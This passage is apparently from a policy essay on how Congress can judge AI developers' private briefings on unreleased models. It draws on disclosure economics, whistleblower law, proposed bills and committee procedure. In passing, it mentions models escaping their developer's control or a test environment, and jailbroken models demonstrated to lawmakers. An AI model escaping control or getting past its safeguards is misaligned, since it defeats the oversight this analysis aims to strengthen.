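New York's general labor law more clearly protects workers who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, a state legislature, or a member or employee of either, though workers must usually first try to tell their employer. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company went public in November, because federal law protects workers at listed companies who tell a member of Congress about suspected shareholder fraud. Reporting a misleading safety claim would be protected only if the employee reasonably believed that the claim deceived investors.

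The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would add no whistleblower protections for employees. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act contained such protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), so the sponsors dropped them or left them for another bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect disclosures about AI security flaws, including disclosures to Congress. Adding it to any of the reporting bills would give legislators a source of information that the company does not choose.

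### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing confidentially with lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

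Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company's business interests had won. Anthropic replied that the draft contained proposals it had advocated openly since June.

The threshold for blocking a model only weakly supports Hashim's criticism, because the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures and also requires the risk to be imminent. However, the Act's list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons. The Act would also require evaluators to show they are independent to get a license, which is more demanding than registration. Outsiders could make this comparison only because someone leaked the draft.

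A few weeks later, Dario Amodei asked for tougher rules in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

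Sacks's concern is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one. Schiff warned in September against rules that "lock in monopolies". But lawmakers can limit that effect by exempting smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its spending thresholds. The waiting period is an especially poor example of capture because it would mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. The October draft supports Sacks's charge better because it would limit what both Washington and the states could do to the company that wrote it. Daniel Carpenter's test for capture requires showing that policy moved toward the industry's interest, and neither proposal meets it yet because neither is law.

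### The 2024 proposal for early warning

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before officials had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed a broader system in the paper *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Under their plan, a developer or outside tester who found that a model had a dangerous new ability would report it to a single government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the report to the agencies best able to prepare a defense, such as health officials for a biological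 threat. O'Brien and his colleagues asked Congress to designate the coordinator and clarify the law on reporting.

Congress has not done so, but part of the system now exists informally. The private warnings about encryption in 2026 gave some defenders time to prepare, which was the purpose of the 2024 plan. But the developers gave those warnings voluntarily, and there is no public record that Congress received one. A law could require the coordinator to send the intelligence committees a short classified notice whenever it passed on a warning.

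Members of Congress have since proposed smaller pieces of the system. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their own successors. Officials could watch this one dangerous ability as it grows, whereas an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong.

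Moran, Don Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, also launched a House caucus on AI safety in November, with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reports that the caucus plans to gather developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers after a major incident. Hearing from all three would be better than hearing from the developer alone, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so a developer could still decline to come.

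## When a legislator can rely on a private briefing

Most of the information required by reporting laws goes to agencies. A legislator who wants to understand an unreleased model will therefore still depend largely on private briefings, some of which deserve more trust than others.

| Case | Who chose the content | Who else could test it | Record | Second source | What listeners could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
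| Mythos demonstration, May 2026 | Anthropic | Nobody in the room | None public | None in the session | Anything |
| Jailbroken models, April 2026 | Researchers, with some questions from members | Members, at the keyboard | None public, though reporters saw some of the research | None in the session | Anything |
| NSA test of Mythos, 2026 | The NSA | Intelligence agencies | None public | None known | Very little |
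| Encryption findings, 2026 | Two developers and the NSA | The developers, separately | A short joint statement | Britain's cyber agency, relying on the NSA | That a threat existed |
| TikTok, March 2024 | Intelligence officials | Nobody outside government | Classified, then a public court record | TikTok, in public and in court | Opinions without the evidence |
| OpenAI previews, 2023 to 2026 | OpenAI | Customers, after release | None public | METR and Hugging Face, on the 2026 breach only | Anything, but no trading on it |
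| AI Insight Forums, 2023 | Senators, by choosing guests | Anyone, for most arguments | Written statements, no transcript | Many | Anything |
| Sanders briefing, September 2026 | Sanders, by choosing three critics | Anyone, for most arguments | None public | No company | Anything |
| X-ray laser, 1983 to 1986 | Teller and Wood | Livermore, in underground tests | Letters, then GAO's report | Woodruff, orally and to only some officials | Very little |
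| A-12 aircraft, 1988 to 1991 | The Navy and its contractors | Pentagon analysts | Cost reports | Analysts, whom senior officials discounted | Little |
| FDA meetings | The company, within FDA rules | FDA reviewers | Official minutes, with gaps for Aduhelm | Outside advisers, for some drugs | Little before approval |

Secrecy explains less of the difference than one might expect. House members were free to discuss the Mythos demonstration but didn't know whether they had seen a typical run. Pentagon analysts worked under much tighter secrecy and still got the A-12's costs roughly right. But neither those analysts nor the FDA's statisticians changed the decision in their case, because a second source is of little use unless the decision-maker hears from it directly.

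### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied when a listener can trust someone who chooses which facts to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but a lie would be discovered when the buyer opens the box later. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number even when it is low.

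The same reasoning applies when everyone knows that a developer has measured how often its model escapes a test environment. A developer with an excellent result will publish it. Legislators will then assume that a silent developer has a worse result, so one with a merely good result will publish too, and so on down to the worst, a process economists call unraveling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has many pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom also pointed out that the proof assumes the buyer can verify both the product information and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Legislators at a demonstration can rarely verify that statement.

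The FDA's rejection letters show that companies can disclose much less than the theory predicts. When a company announced a rejection, investors could be fairly sure that the FDA had sent a letter explaining it, yet companies left most of the FDA's criticisms out of their press releases. Investors didn't know how many criticisms there were or how serious they were, and many were probably less suspicious than Grossman's buyer. For unraveling to work, a legislator has to be openly suspicious of silence, which is awkward when the developer came voluntarily.

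Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data, much like a legislator in an hour-long briefing. The salesman shows this buyer the best ones. Suppose a model's scores on some task are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If a company runs the task 20 times and shows the best three results, those three will average about 0.9. A listener who knows about the other 17 runs can correct for this, as Milgrom's buyer does by assuming that none of the hidden results beats the worst one shown. A listener who thinks there were only three runs will greatly overestimate the model's average score, even though all three results are true.

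### When the company may have no result

A developer can also be silent because it never ran the test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would not affect their company's future earnings. In one, outsiders cannot tell whether the manager has any information to withhold.

A small example shows how much a company is protected by legislators' uncertainty about whether it has a test result. Suppose the result, x, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, with higher results better for the company. The company has a result with probability p. It can show the result or stay silent, but it can't fake one, and it wants legislators' estimate of x to be as high as possible.

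The company will show any result that beats the estimate legislators would form from its silence. Call that estimate t. Legislators know that silence can come from two kinds of company:

- With probability 1 − p, the company has no result, and the best guess for x is ½.
- With probability pt, the company is hiding a result below t, and the best guess is t/2.

The estimate after silence is the weighted average of those two guesses:

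t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0, and the positive solution is t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the company has a result (p) | It hides results below (t) | How often it is silent | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | Never | None |

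When legislators think there is a 60 percent chance that the company ran the test (p = 0.6), a company with a result of 0.3 will withhold it, because legislators who aren't shown a result will guess 0.39, which is better than the true figure. Even when legislators are 99 percent sure that the company ran the test, it can hide a result in the worst 9 percent without looking worse than if it had disclosed it.

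Mandatory testing makes a company's silence informative because it rules out the innocent explanation that the company never ran the test. If the law requires a test and legislators know the company obeyed, p is 1 and the threshold falls to zero. In the example, the company then discloses every result, even if the law doesn't require it to publish them. A weaker rule that raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 still nearly doubles the share of silences that conceal something, which gives a legislator who hears nothing a much better reason to press.

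Disclosure is sometimes costly, which gives companies another innocent reason for silence. For example, a developer might withhold a result because publishing it would help attackers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure is fragile in markets where disclosure can be costly. Wherever an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists, the full-disclosure equilibrium fails a test called neologism-proofness. Roughly, some silent companies could explain themselves in a way that listeners would have reason to believe. A legislator should therefore read less into silence about the details of an attack than into silence about a failure rate, since revealing a failure rate does little harm.

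### Companies that gain by looking dangerous

The example assumes that the company wants a high score. A developer that wants strict rules, or wants to sell a powerful hacking tool to the government, may prefer its model to look dangerous. If legislators know this, they can reverse the reasoning. If a higher x means a safer model and p is 0.6, the company now hides results above 0.61, so its silence is mildly reassuring.

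Legislators face a harder problem when they don't know whether the company wants to look safe or dangerous. Suppose the two are equally likely, and everyone knows the company has run the test. A hidden score is then equally likely to be low or high, so legislators who hear nothing guess 0.5. A company that wants to look safe hides scores below 0.5, and one that wants to look dangerous hides scores above it, so half of all results stay secret even though p is 1.

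An AI developer's aims in Washington can change or conflict, which can make them unclear to a legislator. Mandatory testing alone won't make a company with unclear aims disclose the results, so the law also has to require the company to report them. Where no such law exists, it helps to ask before a briefing what the company wants from Congress that month.

### Questions and hands-on tests

A committee can recreate some of the effect of mandatory testing by asking about the tests directly. A developer that never mentions a bad test is merely silent, but one that denies having run it is lying. During a formal committee review, that lie could be a crime. A standard list might ask:

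- Which tests did the company run on this model, including those it is not presenting?
- How many times did it run the task it is demonstrating, and how many runs failed?
- Who chose the target, and did anyone help the model?
- How did an older model, a rival's model or a skilled person do on the same task?
- Which employees disagree with the presentation, and may the committee talk to them?

The company should also sign a statement that the answers are complete. This is the closest practical substitute for Milgrom's assumption that the buyer can tell when information is being withheld.

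Publishing questions also lets outsiders see which ones a company avoids. According to Senator Gillibrand's office, a group of senators asked AI companies in 2026 about military uses of their technology, including how Congress would learn of unlawful use, and gave them until April 3 to reply.

Question lists take staff time, and a company that knows the questions can rehearse its answers. The lists may also discourage testing. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that a sender who can choose whether to gather evidence will gather none if doing so costs enough. A developer that must declare every test might likewise avoid the ones it expects to fail. The paper also finds that the sender has enough reason to gather evidence only when certifying it is costly, so making disclosure free might not produce more evidence. The surest response is to require every developer to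 run a few named tests.

Hands-on testing helps prevent a company from showing only the runs it has selected. Someone who doesn't work for the company chooses the task, ideally on the day, and repeats it. Repetition matters because even an honest demonstration can mislead if it is short. A model that fails one run in ten has a 73 percent chance of getting through three runs without a failure, but only a 4 percent chance of getting through 30.

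The simplest version, in which members type their own questions, costs almost nothing, as the April session with jailbroken models showed, but it proves little about how often a model fails. Serious testing is expensive. METR's investigation of OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits to cover less than three weeks of events. Testing a hacking model also requires a secure system to attack and people who can run it safely. A committee would normally have to borrow both from a government laboratory.

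### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what executives tell legislators can't be checked at the time, such as how worried they are or what they expect the next model to do. Economists call this cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard analysis, shows that such talk can still be informative when the two sides want roughly the same thing, but becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

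Suppose a model's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 1, and a legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger. The company knows the danger and wants rules that are 0.1 more lenient. If the legislator believed any number the company gave, the company would subtract 0.1, so exact numbers are not credible. But the company can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The legislator then sets the rules at the midpoint of the range, 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A company whose model has a danger of exactly 0.7 would like rules of 0.6. Both responses are 0.25 away from that, so it has no reason to switch messages. Companies whose models are below or above 0.7 prefer to tell the truth.

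If the company wants rules 0.25 more lenient, the legislator learns nothing even from these two messages. If their interests are close enough, a legislator can therefore reasonably believe a developer that says its new model is much more dangerous than the last, while ignoring any precise figure it gives.

People seem to be somewhat more honest than these models assume. In a survey of research on cheap talk, Farrell and Rabin described bargaining experiments in which people did better than the theoretical limit for self-interested negotiators, and suggested that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. That may be true of some executives too, but a legislator can't easily tell which ones.

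Grossman suggested that when a product's quality is hard to verify, the seller can guarantee against a visible breakdown, and buyers should conclude that a seller who offers less than a full guarantee is trying to mislead them about quality. When Sam Altman told members in early 2023 that GPT-4 would have better security controls, a member could have asked what OpenAI would do if people got around them within a month. A developer could promise to restrict a model until it had repaired the safeguards. It would be hard to agree on what counts as a breakdown, because someone eventually gets around almost every model's safeguards. A developer might also refuse to make such a promise for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

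### Telling two audiences different things

A developer can tell legislators one thing in private and its customers another. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) found that privacy can make such a speaker either more or less credible.

Privacy can make a developer more honest with legislators when another audience, such as its customers, would punish it for honesty. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that it can't fix without government help. The help is worth 2 to the company, but it would lose 3 if customers heard about the flaw, so it doesn't disclose the flaw publicly. It does admit the flaw in a private briefing, and legislators can believe it because a company without the flaw gains nothing from help it doesn't need. The developers' private warnings about encryption were probably candid partly for this reason.

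Privacy hurts if the company wants its audiences to believe opposite things. Imagine a developer that always wants legislators to think its model is powerful and customers to think it is tame:

| The model really is | Gain if legislators think it powerful | Loss if customers think it powerful | Net effect of calling it powerful in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Tame | 1 | 2 | −1 |

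When a developer meets legislators and customers separately in private, it tells legislators that the model is powerful and customers that it is tame, regardless of the truth, so neither group should believe what it is told. When the developer has to address both groups at once, it calls the model powerful only if that is true, so both groups can believe the claim.

These results concern claims that nobody can check. *Lobbying with two audiences* also considers statements that a sender can certify, and finds that part of the analysis reverses. Speaking in public no longer reveals information that the sender would have kept from both audiences in private, but private meetings can reveal everything when a public one would not. In that situation the sender always prefers to speak publicly, so a company that offers to hold an open hearing may still have something to hide.

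A committee could use both findings by hearing sensitive test results in private and requiring the company to make its promises and assurances in public. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) supports combining private and public statements, at least for claims that can't be checked, because a sender who uses both can keep some of the commitment that comes from speaking publicly.

Another option is to publish the minutes once the model is on sale, so that people can check some claims that would otherwise go unverified. But the company may be less candid in the meeting if it knows its customers will eventually read the minutes. Delaying publication until the company has repaired a flaw prevents much of this loss of candor if the company mainly fears losing customers, but helps less if it fears lawsuits. Someone also has to remove attack details and trade secrets from the minutes, which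 adds work for the few aides who understand them.

### Opposing experts in the room

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that a listener can get good information from a single interested party if the listener is sophisticated, knows what the party wants and knows what to ask about. A less sophisticated listener can still reach the right decision if the parties compete. For this to work, whenever the listener is about to make a mistake, at least one party must prefer the correct decision and be able to prove what it is.

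Both parts of that condition are hard to meet. The guests at Schumer's forum on long-term risk disagreed strongly, but most of them could not have disproved a developer's account of its unreleased models. Two developers with the same data would make poor opponents when their interests coincide, such as on whether companies should be liable for harm their models cause. The testimony of Google's Sandra Joyce about weaker models suggested that they might be better opponents on whether one of them has exaggerated its lead.

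The most useful person to challenge a developer's briefing is someone who has used the model and has little reason to please the developer. This might be a government tester, an outside investigator or an employee who disagrees with the company's presentation. An independent critic could also challenge the briefing if the developer shares its results a week or two in advance.

A developer that shares results with a critic will probably demand a confidentiality agreement, which could stop the critic from warning the public. The developer may also cancel a voluntary briefing rather than face a critic, though a committee that can credibly threaten a subpoena can reduce that risk. Legislators sometimes take any disagreement between experts as proof that nobody knows, even when one expert has much better evidence. Asking each side what result would change its mind can make that difference in evidence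 easier to see.

### Staff who can judge the answers

All of these procedures require someone in Congress who understands the replies. Legislative staff now have ordinary AI tools. The Senate's Sergeant at Arms has approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. In *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, Hemingway (2026) told appropriators that the Sergeant at Arms's office supplies senators with "risk-assessed technology". According to FedScoop, each Senate employee can get a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The approval memo, which appears in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, recommends Copilot for tasks such as research and preparing briefing material.

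An aide can therefore try a company's released models before its executives visit, at almost no cost. But a chatbot license doesn't give the aide access to a restricted model like Mythos, let alone the computing power to test one properly. The license may also make Congress more dependent on the companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that staff use AI to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. An aide who uses ChatGPT to prepare questions for OpenAI should at least try a competitor's model as well.

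Cleared technical staff would help most with briefings like the one on the NSA's Mythos test, where a senator needs someone who knows what to ask. The House limits each member to two cleared aides, so clearing an AI specialist may leave an office with one fewer cleared aide to cover defense or intelligence. Committees could share specialists, but would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Many of these specialists would later go to work for those companies, which gives them a reason not to make enemies there.

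Congress used to have a larger source of technical advice in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office. The OTA produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

In April 1984, OTA published a paper on space-based missile defense by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary. Carter had access to classified research but wrote an unclassified paper, in which he concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defense was too remote to guide public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA asked outside experts to review it and stood by it. When Teller was telling senior officials about his desk-sized laser eight months later, any member of Congress who heard similar claims could already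 read Carter's skeptical assessment.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million in its last full year, or perhaps twice that in today's money. Critics complained that it was slow and duplicated others' work. Slowness would be a bigger problem for AI, because many OTA studies took more than a year and a model can be obsolete by then. A revived office would need to produce short assessments within weeks, with less outside review than OTA's best work had. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could restart the office by funding it. The Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team since 2019 and does some of the same work. Neither it nor a revived OTA would have an automatic right to see a private company's unreleased model.

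A select committee could combine technical staff with legal power. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed one for the Senate in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen during the contest for majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). The committee would have "the power and resources" to keep up with AI and complement the existing committees. He also called for policies that support outside evaluators, and wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI.

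Even well-connected senators currently have trouble getting basic information. In August 2026 Mark Warner, who had already heard about the NSA's Mythos test, joined four other Democrats in asking the administration what its policy was on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). A select committee with subpoena power could demand an answer. Opening formal reviews would also make it easier to apply the false-statement law to what companies told the committee.

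If developers briefed a single committee, its dozen or so senators would meet the same few companies all year and might gradually adopt the developers' view of which rules are reasonable. Other committees could lose their briefings and the habit of asking technical questions, leaving most senators to rely on colleagues they cannot check, as they did with Warner's account of the Mythos test. The Senate could limit these risks by letting any senator attend the committee's briefings and by requiring the committee to publish a list of them, with the company, date and model for each. The list would reveal very little to an attacker, and would let reporters and other senators ask about briefings they would otherwise not have known about.
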